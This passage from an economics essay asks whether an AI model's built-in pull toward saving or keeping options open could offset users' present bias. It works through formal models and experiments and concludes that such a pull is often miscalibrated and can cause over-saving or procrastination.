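The same reasoning can produce an exact hyperbola. If the reward faces a constant but unknown risk λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If a person's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the average of that probability is 1/(1 + mt), which falls quickly at first and then flattens out.

An assistant that favours saving has no bias to correct in a person like this. She may spend her bonus because relatives will ask for whatever she keeps, or because she doubts that the savings scheme is sound. The long-run standard already allows for such risks, so pushing her to wait would introduce an error. The assistant can also overcorrect when a measured β reflects both present bias and reasonable doubt. If a measured β of 0.90 combines a true β of 0.95 with an equally large discount for reasonable doubt, an assistant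 that offsets the full 0.90 gives the future about 5 percent too much weight.

But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't produce the reversal on payday. If she planned a month ago to save the bonus despite the risk, and has learned nothing new since, the risk on payday is no greater than she expected. The money experiments also show little sign of doubt. Imai and colleagues found that studies that took steps to reduce distrust of later payments reported, if anything, slightly more present bias than those that didn't, although the difference depended on what else they controlled for.

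### Whether people save too little

Even people with a low β may end up saving about the right amount. *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?* (Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun, 2006) used a nationally representative sample from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, to calculate how much each household should have accumulated given its earnings history. The model allows for uncertain lifetimes, medical bills, unstable earnings, taxes, pensions and Social Security. A 2004 version of the paper reported that fewer than 20 percent of households had less wealth in 1992 than the model's target, and that the shortfalls were generally small. The model also accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in wealth between households. *Are All Americans Saving ‘Optimally’ for Retirement?* (Scholz and Seshadri, 2008) extended the method to Americans born before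 1954 and found only 4 percent below the target.

Other measures are much bleaker. *Will the real retirement crisis please stand up?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, contrasts the 4 percent with the National Retirement Risk Index, which was then 44 percent. *Is There a Retirement Crisis?*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, cites estimates as high as 85 percent of American households, with a total shortfall of perhaps $14 trillion.

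Much of the disagreement is about the savings target. The bleaker measures count a household as short if it can't maintain its pre-retirement income or living standard. In a life-cycle model, people can plan to spend less in old age if they are impatient in the ordinary sense. The long-run standard also allows this, since it removes present bias but leaves δ unchanged. However, the modeler must decide how patient people really are, and a lower δ makes more households look adequately prepared.

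People can have present bias and still save enough for retirement. Social Security and many pensions take money before a worker can spend it and return it only in old age, which may be why so many households reach their savings targets. In second-best terms, these schemes already offset present bias. If they have brought retirement saving to about the right level, an assistant that adds its own bias toward saving will push it too high. The same household may still pay credit card interest at age 35 because it overspends from month to month, so the assistant could help with that while harming the household's retirement plans.

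*Lifetime Earnings, Social Security Benefits, and the Adequacy of Retirement Wealth Accumulation* covers married couples in which the husband was between 51 and 61 in 1992 and worked full time. It ranks them by wealth relative to lifetime earnings. The lowest quarter saved less than their target in the paper's model, couples in the middle saved at least as much as theirs, and those near the top saved significantly more. These couples are now well past retirement age, so the proportions may differ among the people who would use an assistant today. If the proportions are similar, a bias toward saving would correct a shortfall for roughly one couple in four and push many of the others further past their target.

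## When the two distortions cancel

The strength of pull that helps a user depends on how present-biased she is. In the earlier example of the bonus, with β = 0.8, she compared a holiday worth 10 with savings that she counted as only 9.6 on payday. Suppose the assistant multiplies the weight on later benefits by a pull factor k, where k = 1 means no pull. She then compares 10 with 9.6k, so any k above 1.04 leads her to save the bonus, which is the right choice by the long-run standard. But if the money would buy something worth only 9 next year, she should take the holiday. She then compares 10 with 7.2k, so any k above 1.39 leads her to save by mistake. Only a k between 1.04 and 1.39 leads to the right choice in both cases.

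Yes-or-no choices like these hide small errors because k can change a good deal without changing the answer. But when she divides money between now and later, every change in k alters the amount she spends.

### Dividing money between two periods

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. A user has wealth W to spend over two periods. Spending x dollars gives her enjoyment of ln x, so each extra dollar in the same period adds less. Her money earns no interest, and δ = 1. By the long-run standard she should choose the spending c that maximizes ln c + ln(W − c), which is W/2. On payday she maximizes ln c + β ln(W − c) instead, and spends W/(1 + β). The assistant takes her payday preferences at face value, adds its pull, and maximizes

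ln c + kβ ln(W − c)

so with the assistant she spends W/(1 + kβ). If β = 0.7, she spends 58.8 percent of her wealth in the first period without the pull. With k = 1.2 she spends 54.3 percent, with k = 1.43 exactly half, and with k = 2 only 41.7 percent. (Here k means the effect on the final choice. If she sometimes overrules the assistant, the effective k is smaller than the one in its program.)

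Write w for the product kβ, which is the weight that the final choice gives to the later period. The two distortions cancel when w = 1, that is, when k = 1/β. For any other w, we can measure the harm by comparing her enjoyment over both periods with the most she could have had. She spends W/(1 + w) now and wW/(1 + w) later, when she should have spent W/2 each time. Her loss is

2 ln(W/2) − ln(W/(1 + w)) − ln(wW/(1 + w)) = ln((1 + w)²/(4w))

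The formula gives the same loss for w and for 1/w. With w = 0.7 she spends 58.8 percent now and 41.2 percent later, and with w = 1/0.7 the shares are reversed. The two outcomes are equally good by the long-run standard because it weights the two periods equally. Without the pull, w equals β, so her loss is the same as with no pull when kβ = 1/β, or k = 1/β². A pull between 1 and 1/β² leaves her better off than no pull, and a stronger one leaves her worse off.

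| β | Pull that cancels the bias (1/β) | Pull beyond which it does harm (1/β²) | Cost of the bias without any pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.03% of wealth |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.6% of wealth |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.7% of wealth |

The last column gives the share of her wealth she could lose at the outset without being worse off, if she divided the rest evenly. If she has $30,000, present bias costs her the equivalent of about $10 in the first row, $471 in the second and $1,716 in the third.

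When a user's present bias is weak, an assistant's bias toward accumulation can cost her far more than it could save her. An assistant with k = 2 exactly offsets the bias of a user with β = 0.5 and saves her the whole $1,716. It overcorrects for a user with β = 0.7, but still reduces her loss from $471 to $420. For a user with β = 0.95, it raises the loss from $10 to about $1,480, and no value of k could have saved her more than the $10. Estimates of the average β are near 0.95 in experiments with money and between 0.5 and 0.7 in models of household finances. The argument is therefore strong if the household estimates describe the choice at hand, but has little force if the experimental estimates fit better.

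A pull that is too weak costs much less than one that is too strong. Near the ideal, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so a pull that goes about halfway to the ideal removes most of the loss. With β = 0.7, a pull of 1.2 reduces the loss from $471 to $114.

In Lipsey's similar example of offsetting taxes, the offset could be about twice its ideal size before it did net harm. Here the break-even pull is the square of the ideal pull. This holds for the logarithm and for any other enjoyment that rises ever more slowly with spending, because a user with kβ = 1/β still ends up with the same two amounts as without the pull, in reverse order. Ordinary impatience makes little difference. With δ = 0.95 and β = 0.7, the break-even pull is still about 2.04.

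### How strong the pull would be

Designers don't usually multiply the weight on the future. They add a term, like the Lunar Lander copilot's bonus for empowerment. If the assistant adds a weight λ on the logarithm of what is left, it maximizes

ln c + β ln(W − c) + λ ln(W − c)

and kβ = β + λ. The bias and the pull cancel when λ = 1 − β, and the pull does harm when λ exceeds 1/β − β. For β = 0.7 these values are 0.3 and 0.73, and for β = 0.95 they are 0.05 and 0.10.

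Counting options gives a term of almost exactly this kind. If the shop in the earlier example sold G goods instead of two, a shopper with n coins could leave with any of (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + G)/G! combinations. When n is much larger than G, the natural logarithm of this number is about G ln n minus a constant. An assistant that measures her empowerment in natural logarithms and gives it a weight of θ therefore behaves as if λ = θG.

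With two goods in the shop, θ = 0.15 gives λ = 0.3, which exactly cancels a β of 0.7. If the shop has 30 goods, and her present bias and the assistant's program stay the same, λ rises to 4.5. She then spends only 16 percent of her wealth in the first period, which is as bad for her as losing about a quarter of her wealth and dividing the rest evenly between the periods.

This is a serious difficulty for premise 5, which requires the two distortions to be close in size. The strength of the pull depends on how the designer counts goods, which units the program uses and how heavily it weights the result, and none of these has any connection with β. (A designer can choose θ to match a particular β, of course, but then somebody has measured β and tuned the assistant to it, and the cancellation is no longer a lucky side effect.)

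### The same correction by another standard

*Overcompensating for Present Bias* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches the opposite conclusion with nearly the same mathematics. It models a person who knows about her bias and corrects for it herself by multiplying the weight she gives to later periods. She divides her wealth over three periods, and her utility is logarithmic. As in the two-period model, a factor of 1/β cancels the bias. Yet with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the preprint reports that this correction lowers her welfare by about 3.9 percent and that she does best with no correction at all.

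The preprint measures her welfare by the uncorrected preferences, so it counts any departure from them as a loss. It also gives the three periods weights of 1, βδ and β²δ², whereas standard quasi-hyperbolic discounting would make the third weight βδ². Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by βδ, or 0.63, which is steady discounting and never produces a reversal on payday. She is very impatient but has no present bias, so the long-run standard would give no reason to correct her choices either.

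The disagreement about standards remains after this correction, though. By her payday preferences, the two-period user with β = 0.7 loses the equivalent of 1.6 percent of her wealth when her bias is cancelled, almost exactly what she gains by the long-run standard. Because the loss and the gain are about the same size, anyone who defends the pull also has to defend the long-run standard.

### Errors that offset each other within one person

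The nearest precedents in economics concern biases within one person. Besharov models someone who decides how much effort to put today into a project that will pay off tomorrow. This person overestimates what the effort will achieve, gives the present too much weight, and feels regret or self-satisfaction depending on how hard he works. Besharov treats the right decision as the one a person with none of the three biases would make.

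In an invented example, each unit of effort brings a benefit of 10 tomorrow, and e units bring a disutility of e²/2 today, so the best effort is 10 units and the net benefit is 50. The person has β = 0.7, overestimates the benefit by 30 percent, and gets 0.9 of self-satisfaction from each unit. He therefore works 0.7 × 1.3 × 10 + 0.9 = 10 units, which is the best effort. The net benefit excludes self-satisfaction, as in Besharov.

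| Biases removed | Effort | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Self-satisfaction | 9.1 | 49.6 |
| Overconfidence | 7.9 | 47.8 |
| Present bias | 13.9 | 42.4 |
| Overconfidence and self-satisfaction | 7 | 45.5 |
| Present bias and self-satisfaction | 13 | 45.5 |
| Present bias and overconfidence | 10.9 | 49.6 |
| All three | 10 | 50 |

Besharov draws three conclusions from his model. The first is that when only some of a person's biases are known, correcting all the known ones may help or harm. In the table, a friend who had noticed the overconfidence and the self-satisfaction but not the present bias would correct both and reduce the net benefit to 45.5. The second is that when correction takes time or money, it may be best to leave some bias in place. A user with β = 0.95 and $30,000 shouldn't spend an afternoon setting up safeguards that can gain her at most $10.

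He also concludes that if nobody knows the right decision, finding biases does not prove that the person is making a mistake. Here three biases affect one decision, so many combinations of them produce 10 units of effort. An observer who measured all three accurately, but didn't know that 10 was best, would probably conclude that this person needed help.

Besharov also gives a reason why offsetting errors might be common within one person. If something weeds out bad decisions, the biases that survive may well be ones that work tolerably together. No similar process has matched an assistant's bias toward accumulation to its user's present bias.

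### Confidence and willpower

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) study two of these biases in more detail. A person chooses whether to make an effort that costs c. It succeeds with probability θ, which depends on her ability, and success brings a benefit V one period later. Looking ahead, she wants to make the effort if θ is above c/(δV). When the day comes, she makes it only if θ is above a higher threshold, c/(βδV). If θ lies between the two thresholds, she puts off work she had planned to do.

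Suppose the effort has a disutility of 4, success has a utility of 10, β = 0.8 and δ = 1. She plans to work if her chance of success is above 40 percent, but on the day she works only if she thinks it is above 50 percent. Exaggerating her chances by a quarter would correct this, because a true 40 percent would look like 50. The ideal exaggeration factor is again 1/β. If she exaggerates by 60 percent instead, she will start projects with a true chance of only 31 percent, which she would do better to skip.

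Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why someone might prefer not to learn how able she is. Continuing the example, suppose her chance of success is equally likely to be 38, 48 or 80 percent. If she doesn't know which, she goes by the average of 55 percent and always works, for an average net gain of 1.53. If she finds out, she works only when the chance is 80 percent, and her average gain drops to 1.33. When she doesn't know, she works on some projects that aren't worth it, but she also doesn't abandon others that are. But if the lowest chance is 30 percent rather than 38, the average gain from not knowing falls to 1.27, and she is better off finding out. Bénabou and Tirole also cite psychological evidence that people with high self-esteem persevere more after an initial failure but sometimes persist at tasks nobody could solve.

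In Bénabou and Tirole's model of how people manage their own beliefs, a person who habitually forgets bad news knows that she does, so she can't fully trust the good news she remembers. An assistant that only gives advice may have a similar problem. If the user knows that it exaggerates the value of saving by 43 percent, she can mark its estimates down by the same factor and make her payday choice anyway. The assistant's bias is more likely to affect what she saves if she lets it act for her or doesn't know that it exaggerates, though it is hard to recommend keeping her unaware.

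### Two errors about retirement

Of Rabin's examples, the one about overestimated retirement needs is closest to saving. In the two-period model, a person with β = 0.7 who thinks later spending will matter 1.43 times as much as it really will saves half her wealth. An adviser who corrects that belief but not her present bias reduces her saving to 41 percent. Her overestimate has the same effect as the assistant's bias toward accumulation, but the error is her own.

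It is unclear whether people make this mistake. In 2018 Dan Ariely and Aline Holzwarth argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that most people dramatically underestimate how much they will need. If so, the two errors add together, and correcting either one helps. The economist Larry Kotlikoff calls their main conclusion invalid in *WSJ Article on Retirement Gets it Wrong* (2018), but he also mentions that people tend to underestimate how long they will live, which would lead them to save less. Both the direction and the size of the error are therefore in dispute.

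Pairs of opposing biases also make it easy to explain any outcome. Collins (2018), in *Opposing biases*, gives the example of a gamble. If someone takes it and loses, he was overconfident, and if he turns it down, he was loss averse. The second-best argument could explain any level of saving in the same way. If a user saves about the right amount, her bias and the assistant's pull have cancelled, and if she saves too little or too much, the pull was too weak or too strong. To test the claim, a researcher would need to measure the user's β in choices made without the assistant, measure k separately, and then check whether the user spends the share of her wealth predicted from β and k.

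Legal scholars and economists who write about paternalism have long doubted that anyone could do this well. Rizzo and Whitman (2009) argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* that to correct other people's biases, a policymaker must know, among other things, those people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how the biases interact, what people already do to correct themselves, and how all of this differs from person to person. They conclude that policymakers don't have this knowledge, so paternalist policies should not be presumed to do good.

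Unlike a policymaker, who must set one rule for a whole country, an assistant can observe many choices by a single user. But it can also overcorrect if the user already corrects for her own bias. Suppose a user with β = 0.7 keeps to a budget that brings her spending down to half her wealth. If her assistant measures her bias in choices that the budget doesn't cover, then applies the factor of 1.43 that would cancel it, she will oversave by as much as she undersaved before the budget.

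### An experiment with two biases

Carpenter and Benscheidt (2019), in *Advanced Counter-Biasing*, used present bias to counter another bias, choking, in which people perform worse because the stakes are high. They reasoned that a prize paid later feels smaller to someone with present bias, so delaying it should reduce the pressure without changing what she can win.

They recruited 199 students at Middlebury College to solve simple puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of 12 numbers between 0 and 10, and the student had to find the two that added up to exactly 10. Anyone who solved at least 10 grids in four minutes won a prize. Every student played once for $5 and once for $50, in an order that varied at random between sessions. Half the students, chosen at random, would receive the $50 prize in cash right afterwards. The others would collect it from their campus mailboxes two months later.

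High stakes didn't hurt performance on average. Students solved 8.16 grids when playing for $50 and 7.48 when playing for $5. But 16 percent won the small prize and then failed to win the large one, and 42 percent solved fewer grids for the large prize than for the small one. (The second figure partly reflects luck, since many people would do worse in one of two identical rounds.)

| Outcome | Effect of the delay on all students | How much larger the effect was with present bias |
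|---|---|---|
| Won $5 but failed to win $50 | 9 points lower, not statistically significant | 21 points |
| Solved fewer grids for $50 than for $5 | 14 points lower | 39 points |
| Share of the possible $60 won | 15 points higher | 30 points |

After adjustment for students' characteristics, the delay made almost no difference for students without present bias. Those with present bias won about 33 percentage points more of the $60, or almost $20, when payment came later. Carpenter and Benscheidt found that neither distrust of the later payment nor ordinary impatience explained the difference well.

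The effects on this group look too large to take at face value. A student with β = 0.9 would value a delayed $50 at $45, before any ordinary discounting. So small a change seems unlikely to matter that much when raising the prize from $5 to $50 had, on average, improved performance. Only about 80 students had a measured β below 1, and the average for the whole sample was 1.01, which means no present bias. Carpenter and Benscheidt estimated β from 12 hypothetical questions that students answered after the task, and the average was lower in the group with delayed payment (0.98) than in the other (1.04). The delay was randomly assigned, so its effect on all the students is more trustworthy than the comparison between those with and without present bias.

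Winning more often did not necessarily make students better off, because the winners had to wait. Carpenter and Benscheidt therefore weighed each student's better chance of winning against the lower value of a later prize. On one calculation, 62 percent of students were better off. When they accounted for the delay helping students with present bias more than others, the share fell to 47 percent overall but was 75 percent among students with present bias. These calculations treat β as a real reduction in the value of a later prize. The long-run standard would leave β out but keep ordinary impatience. At the students' average discount rate of about 0.5 percent a day, waiting two months still reduces the value of a prize by a quarter.

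The experiment supports the general idea that one bias can reduce the harm from another, at least in a short task with a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence about saving, where more is not always better. Also, present bias reduced the harm in the experiment, whereas in the second-best argument it is the bias that needs to be offset.

The delay also works through each student's own present bias, so it has little effect on the perceived stakes for a student with little bias. The assistant's pull instead affects everyone who uses the assistant, including people with no present bias. A pull of 1.43 would exactly correct the bias of the user with β = 0.7 and $30,000 in savings, but it would cost a user with the same savings and no present bias the equivalent of $471.

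## Decisions in which both distortions push the same way

An assistant's bias toward accumulation can make a user worse off even if it is exactly as strong as her present bias, because it offsets that bias only in some kinds of decision. It counters the temptation to spend a bonus. But when a decision has an immediate downside and a later benefit, present bias makes her put it off, and an assistant biased toward keeping her options open may encourage her to put it off too.

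### Unpleasant tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has to choose a pension fund and can't easily switch afterwards. The paperwork has a disutility of 6. The fund will later bring her a benefit of 10 if she signs up today, or 9 if she signs up tomorrow. With β = 0.9 and δ = 1, signing up today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, and signing up tomorrow is worth 0.9 × (9 − 6) = 2.7. She signs up today, which is also the right choice by the long-run standard. Now suppose her assistant adds a bonus of 0.5 to waiting, because every fund will still be open to her tomorrow. Waiting then scores 3.2, so she puts the paperwork off.

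Neither distortion would have caused the delay alone. By waiting a day, she loses one unit of later benefit, which she counts as 0.9. Waiting also postpones the paperwork, which lowers its weight from 6 to 5.4. Present bias therefore adds 0.6 to the case for waiting, and the assistant adds 0.5. Each is less than the 0.9 she counts as lost, but together they come to 1.1.

If the benefit keeps falling by 1 a day, the comparison has the same result every morning, and a naive user puts off signing up, expecting to do it the next day. By the fifth day the benefit is down to 6, the paperwork is no longer worth doing, and she has lost the net benefit of 4 she would have had without the assistant.

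In the earlier model of saving, the assistant's pull multiplied the weight of the later period by a factor k. If the assistant applied this factor to everything that happens later, k = 1.11 would correct this user's procrastination as well as her spending. But an assistant that counts options raises the value only of what she has not yet used up or decided. That is roughly the same as her later enjoyment when the choice is about money, but she gets the later benefit of the pension only by giving up options.

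| Decision | Present bias favours | The pull favours | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a bonus on a holiday | Spending | Keeping the money | They offset each other |
| Taking a training course that opens up new jobs | Putting it off | Taking it | They offset each other |
| Choosing one fund and giving up the others | Putting it off | Putting it off | They add up |

The assistant would encourage unpleasant tasks that create options. Some saving also begins with a chore, so an assistant with a bias toward saving can still leave its user with no pension. The distinction therefore isn't simply between money and chores.

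### How extra options cause delay

The assistant can also cause delay just by finding more options. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model a person who decides which of several tasks to do as well as when to do it. Each task has a one-time cost c and brings a benefit of v in every later period. She plans to do the task with the best long-run result. But whether she does it today depends on whether the immediate cost looks large next to the benefit she would lose through a short delay. If δ is close to 1, a naive person puts the task off for another day whenever

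(1 − β)c > βv

For example, suppose her employer's pension plan offers one fund. Signing up has a disutility of 10 and brings a benefit of 2 a day for many years. With β = 0.9, a day's delay makes the disutility look smaller by 1 but loses 1.8 of benefit, so she signs up at once. Suppose instead that the plan offers fifty more funds. Comparing them all has a disutility of 50 but brings a benefit of 3 a day, which is better over many years, so she plans to do it. But a day's delay now makes the disutility look smaller by 5 and loses only 2.7 of benefit, so every day she decides to compare the funds tomorrow. She doesn't settle for the first fund because she always expects to have a better one the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin give much the same example, a worker who would join a company retirement plan with one investment option but procrastinates when there are several.

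They also find that people may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. If the same worker were leaving the company in 30 days and the benefits stopped then, comparing the funds wouldn't be worth the trouble, so she would sign up for the first one today. She procrastinates only when enough is at stake to justify an ambitious plan.

The result requires some naivety, but perhaps not much. O'Donoghue and Rabin introduce a partly naive person, who expects to have present bias in future but underestimates it. They show that, however slight her naivety, she procrastinates severely in some situations. Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, shows that one more opportunity to do a task can lead a naive person to finish later and a sophisticated person to finish earlier, even if neither uses it. The sophisticated person may act early because she foresees that a later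 chance would tempt her to wait.

Waiting is sometimes right. The effort a task takes can vary from day to day, and an assistant that lets the user wait for an easier day helps her. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, study this case for an employer who can't observe how hard the task is on a given day. They show that the second-best incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more heavily as time passes. A bonus for keeping the choice open instead rewards delay until the user chooses.

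### Menus and temptation

Economists disagree about whether an unused option can do harm. In 1979 David Kreps modelled a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. In his model an extra option never makes a menu worse, because the person can ignore it, and she may be glad of it if she doesn't yet know what she will want. Assistants that maximize empowerment rely on the same idea.

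Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, keep Kreps's setting but allow a smaller menu to be better. Their example is a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch when asked in the morning but craves a hamburger at noon, and who may therefore choose a vegetarian restaurant. They value a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x is if she commits to it in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is when she chooses. Both maxima are over everything on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option, she also bears a cost of self-control, equal to the most tempting option's v minus the v of the one she picks.

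Suppose that saving the bonus has u = 12 and v = 0, and the holiday has u = 10. A menu with only saving is worth 12. If the holiday's temptation is v = 1.5, she still saves when both are available, but the menu is worth 10.5 because resisting the holiday reduces its value by 1.5. If v = 3, she takes the holiday and the menu is worth 10. Counting options gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the menu with both and 0 bits for saving alone.

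The formula also creates a more serious problem for the second-best argument. Suppose v = 3 and the assistant's pull is strong enough that she saves anyway, with the holiday still available. She gets 12 from saving but loses 3 by resisting, for a total of 9, less than the 10 she would have had from giving in. Whatever the numbers, in this model she already makes the best choice from the menu in front of her, counting the struggle, so an assistant that changes her choice without changing the menu can only hurt her. To help, it would have to take the holiday off the menu.

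In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, resisting temptation doesn't itself lower utility, so the model doesn't have this implication. Which model is more accurate depends partly on how unpleasant it is to refuse something tempting. The loss of utility may be small if the assistant does the refusing and she barely notices, but it could be larger than in the example if she has to argue with the assistant for an evening.

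Gul and Pesendorfer's model also avoids the dispute over whether the earlier self should decide. The user has the same preferences on payday as she had the month before, and at both times she dislikes having the temptation available, so removing it makes her better off.

They may understate the harm of a long menu by assuming that if she prefers menu A to menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This follows if only the most tempting item matters. They acknowledge that temptations might instead accumulate, making the combined menu worse than either one, but set such cases aside for simplicity. A later paper, *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, argues that the assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation. If temptations do accumulate, an assistant that offers its user everything she can afford would be especially harmful to her.

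### Commitment and flexibility

A user who may be tempted, but may also have an unexpected need, has reason both to limit her choices and to keep them open. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos examined this conflict in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In their model, a person decides which choices to leave open before she learns how much she needs money now, and nobody else can check that need. They prove that the best set of choices always imposes a minimum level of saving, and they derive the conditions under which this minimum is the only restriction she needs.

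The two-period model with β = 0.7 shows why a minimum savings commitment can work well. In an ordinary year, the user should spend half her wealth in the first period. In an urgent year, when current spending matters twice as much to her, she should spend two thirds. Without a commitment, she spends 58.8 percent in an ordinary year and 74.1 percent in an urgent one. If she commits to spending exactly half, she spends the right amount in an ordinary year, but in an urgent year she loses the equivalent of 5.5 percent of her wealth, compared with 1.3 percent without any commitment. If she commits only to saving at least a third, she still overspends in an ordinary year but spends exactly the right amount in an urgent one.

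A pull of the right size does even better in this example. With k = 1.43, she spends half in an ordinary year and two thirds in an urgent one, because the pull changes the weight on the future but not her judgment of the need. But a minimum has an advantage when nobody knows the right size, because it never pushes her to save more than the minimum, while a pull that is too strong pushes her to save too much every year. With the 30-good shop described earlier, the assistant would have her spend only 28 percent in an urgent year.

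There is good evidence that some people want commitment and that it raises their saving. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a commitment savings account at a bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Customers who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so it had no advantage for customers who saw no need to restrain themselves. Even so, 202 people, or 28 percent, opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to do so. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group, even though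 most of them had declined it.

An assistant that counts options would advise against this account. For the shopper with ten coins, locking up five of them for a year reduces her options during that year from 6.04 bits to 4.39, and without extra interest she gets nothing in return. So the assistant's bias toward accumulation would lead it to oppose a product that made people accumulate more. This would mainly harm sophisticated users, since they are the ones who ask for such accounts.

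### Changing the set of tasks

Removing options can also help someone finish a project. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a graph, in which each point is a state of progress and each arrow is a step with a cost. At each point, the person finds the path to the end with the lowest perceived cost, counting the next step in full and all later steps at β times their cost. She takes the first step on that path, then recalculates. She quits if the lowest perceived cost exceeds β times the reward for finishing.

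One of their examples is a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for finishing is 16, and she counts future costs and rewards at half their value (β = 1/2). At the start she plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week she counts the cost of that plan as 4 + 2 = 6 and the cost of leaving both projects to the third week as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she does nothing. In the third week she faces a cost of 9 for a reward that she counts as 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one project that week and the other in the third, and finishes with a net benefit of 7. The deadline helps by removing one point from the graph, where two weeks have passed and she has done no projects.

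Delay does the most damage when the effort required grows as she waits. Suppose a job takes 20 percent more effort each day. With β = 0.9, waiting until tomorrow looks like 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times today's effort, so she does it today. If an assistant makes the effort of waiting look a tenth smaller, the figure drops to 0.97, and she waits. She faces the same comparison every morning, and after ten days the job takes 6.2 times as much effort as it did at first. Kleinberg and Oren prove that present bias can multiply effort exponentially only in projects that contain a large version of this pattern, a long series of chances either to finish or to wait. An assistant that tries to keep the chance of finishing later open at every step may create such a project.

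It doesn't follow that fewer options are always better. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, describe a doctoral student with β = 1/3 and a reward of 24, which she counts as 8. After a first project that takes 6 units of effort, she can finish with three small projects that take 2 each, or with a project that takes 1 followed by her supervisor's favourite, which takes 6. She can also avoid the favourite by doing two steps that take 3 and then 7. Left alone, the student plans to do the small projects, changes her mind twice, and takes the third route. Her total effort is 17, although she could have finished with 12.

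The supervisor can get her to do his favourite project by removing the way around it. But if he removes everything except the route he wants, the effort looks like 6 + 7/3 = 8.33 at the start, and she never begins. Having the three small projects as an option gets her to begin, though she won't use it. This is a reason to keep some options that a person will never take, even if they help only because she is wrong about what she will do.

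*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) also lets the guide add steps to the graph. In its example, a team leader wants an engineer to run a thorough evaluation that he would otherwise skip. She removes his shortcut and adds a small connecting step, and he then runs the evaluation and finishes. His original route had a true cost of 22, the lowest available, so his present bias wasn't causing a mistake. The new route has a true cost of 31. The team leader used his bias to get something she wanted. The same method could help a user keep to her own plans or make her follow someone else's.

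The 2026 paper looks for the fewest changes that will make the person do certain tasks and still finish. It proves that this problem is NP-hard even for graphs that are almost trees, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. It also gives a method that is fast when the graph is close to a tree and the possible routes have only a few different total costs. Everyday plans may often be that simple, but the method also requires the guide to know β.

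A guide can sometimes charge a fee for the tempting step instead of removing it. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, prove that fees work at least as well as prohibitions, and that in the best case the person will finish for a reward smaller by a factor of β than prohibitions would require. Often she never pays the fee, because the threat of it keeps her on the planned route.

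An example from *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, also by Albers and Kraft (2017), shows how small the fee can be. A runner with β = 0.51 is preparing for a race. Hard workouts take 3 units of effort in the first week and 9 in the second, and the race then takes only 1. In the second week he can switch to an easy workout that takes 1, but the race will then take 16. The easy workout looks better to him, at 1 + 0.51 × 16 = 9.16 compared with 9 + 0.51 × 1 = 9.51, so he switches. He then finds the race too hard for the reward of 27 and quits. A fee of 0.5 for switching, in the same units, is enough to keep him on the hard workouts. Albers and Kraft also prove that fees designed to work for every β in a given range require at most twice the reward that fees designed for one particular β need.

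An option-preserving assistant may also object less to fees. The runner can still switch if he pays one, so the number of outcomes he can reach stays the same. Such an assistant might therefore accept a small fine for early withdrawals from a savings account, even though it would oppose a lock.

### A second bias that can help or harm

*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) is the closest formal study of how present bias interacts with another error over a series of decisions. The other error is sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to abandon something because of what one has already put into it. In the model, a person who quits suffers a mental penalty of λ times the total cost of the steps taken so far. The model represents present bias by multiplying the cost of the next step by b = 1/β, which leads to the same choices as multiplying everything later by β.

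Suppose a woman wants to take a yoga class that requires 10 of effort and is worth 19 to her. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus a fee of 2 for the class. A deluxe membership costs 4, with no class fee. Without any bias, she would buy the basic membership and attend, for a net benefit of 19 − (10 + 1 + 2) = 6.

Let b = 2 and λ = 1/2. If she buys the basic membership, the remaining cost of 12 looks like 24 on the day of the class. Attending is then worth 19 − 24 = −5 and quitting is worth −0.5 because of regret, so she stays at home. If she buys the deluxe membership, the remaining 10 looks like 20, so attending is worth −1. Quitting is worth −2, because she has already paid 4, so she goes to the class. A sophisticated woman foresees this and buys the deluxe membership. The 4 she pays at once looks like 8, but the plan is still worth 19 − (8 + 10) = 1 to her on the day she joins.

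| Biases | What she does | Actual net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buys basic, attends | 6 |
| Present bias and sunk-cost bias, sophisticated about both | Buys deluxe, attends | 5 |
| Present bias only, sophisticated | Buys nothing | 0 |
| Present bias and sunk-cost bias, naive about both | Buys basic, stays at home | −1 |

Sunk-cost bias is worth 5 to the sophisticated woman, since without it she couldn't trust herself to attend after buying either membership. Talking her out of the bias would make her worse off, as the theory of the second best predicts. An assistant that favours accumulation would probably recommend the basic membership, which leaves her with more money after she joins, but she would waste the fee if she took that advice.

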